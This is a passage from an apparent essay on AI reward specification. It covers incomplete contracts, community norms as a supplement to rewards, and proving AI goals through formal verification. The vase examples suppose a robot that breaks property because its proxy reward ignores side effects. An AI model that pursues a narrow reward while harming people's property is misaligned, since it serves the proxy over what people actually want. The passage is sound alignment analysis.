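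Incomplete contracts work because laws and customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

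A fixed rule to protect vases wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain urgent medical equipment, and then most people wouldn't care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients who need the equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward. An AI system would learn to predict which actions a community would consider wrong in a given context, and penalize those actions when choosing what to do.

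Such norms could supply queries that the designer never listed, such as "Is the vase intact?", but the robot would need a description that includes the vase to answer them. What a community punishes also differs from what people value. For example, if nobody can tell who broke the vase, there may be no punishment to predict.

### The level at which to specify

Formal verification is the practice of proving that software or hardware meets a specification. A 2026 argument from this field is that complex specifications are risky because people have to check them by hand, and because they tend to make the program and the proof more complex too. If a specification covers 20 concerns and any two can interact, there are 190 pairs to consider. Human values are especially hard to specify, since they didn't evolve to be easy to formalise.

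Engineers can sometimes avoid a complicated specification by proving something about a larger system. To verify a program by itself, they need an exact account of what each command in its programming language does. If they also verify the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and state the goal in terms of what the machine does, that account becomes an internal step of the proof. A mistake in it either makes the proof fail or has no effect on the goal. Similarly, the top-level specification of an AI system might not need to describe human values. The system could build its own models of people, and engineers could prove that these models serve a simpler goal.

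In the parcel task, the designer might specify that nobody should have a claim against the warehouse at the end of the day, and treat the robot's reward as an internal detail. A proof that the proxy reward serves this goal would fail if a neighbour owns the vase, because "fast" gives the neighbour a claim. If the warehouse owns the vase, the proof could succeed even though the robot breaks the vase. A mistake inside the system is harmless only with respect to the top-level goal, so someone still has to compare that goal with what people want.
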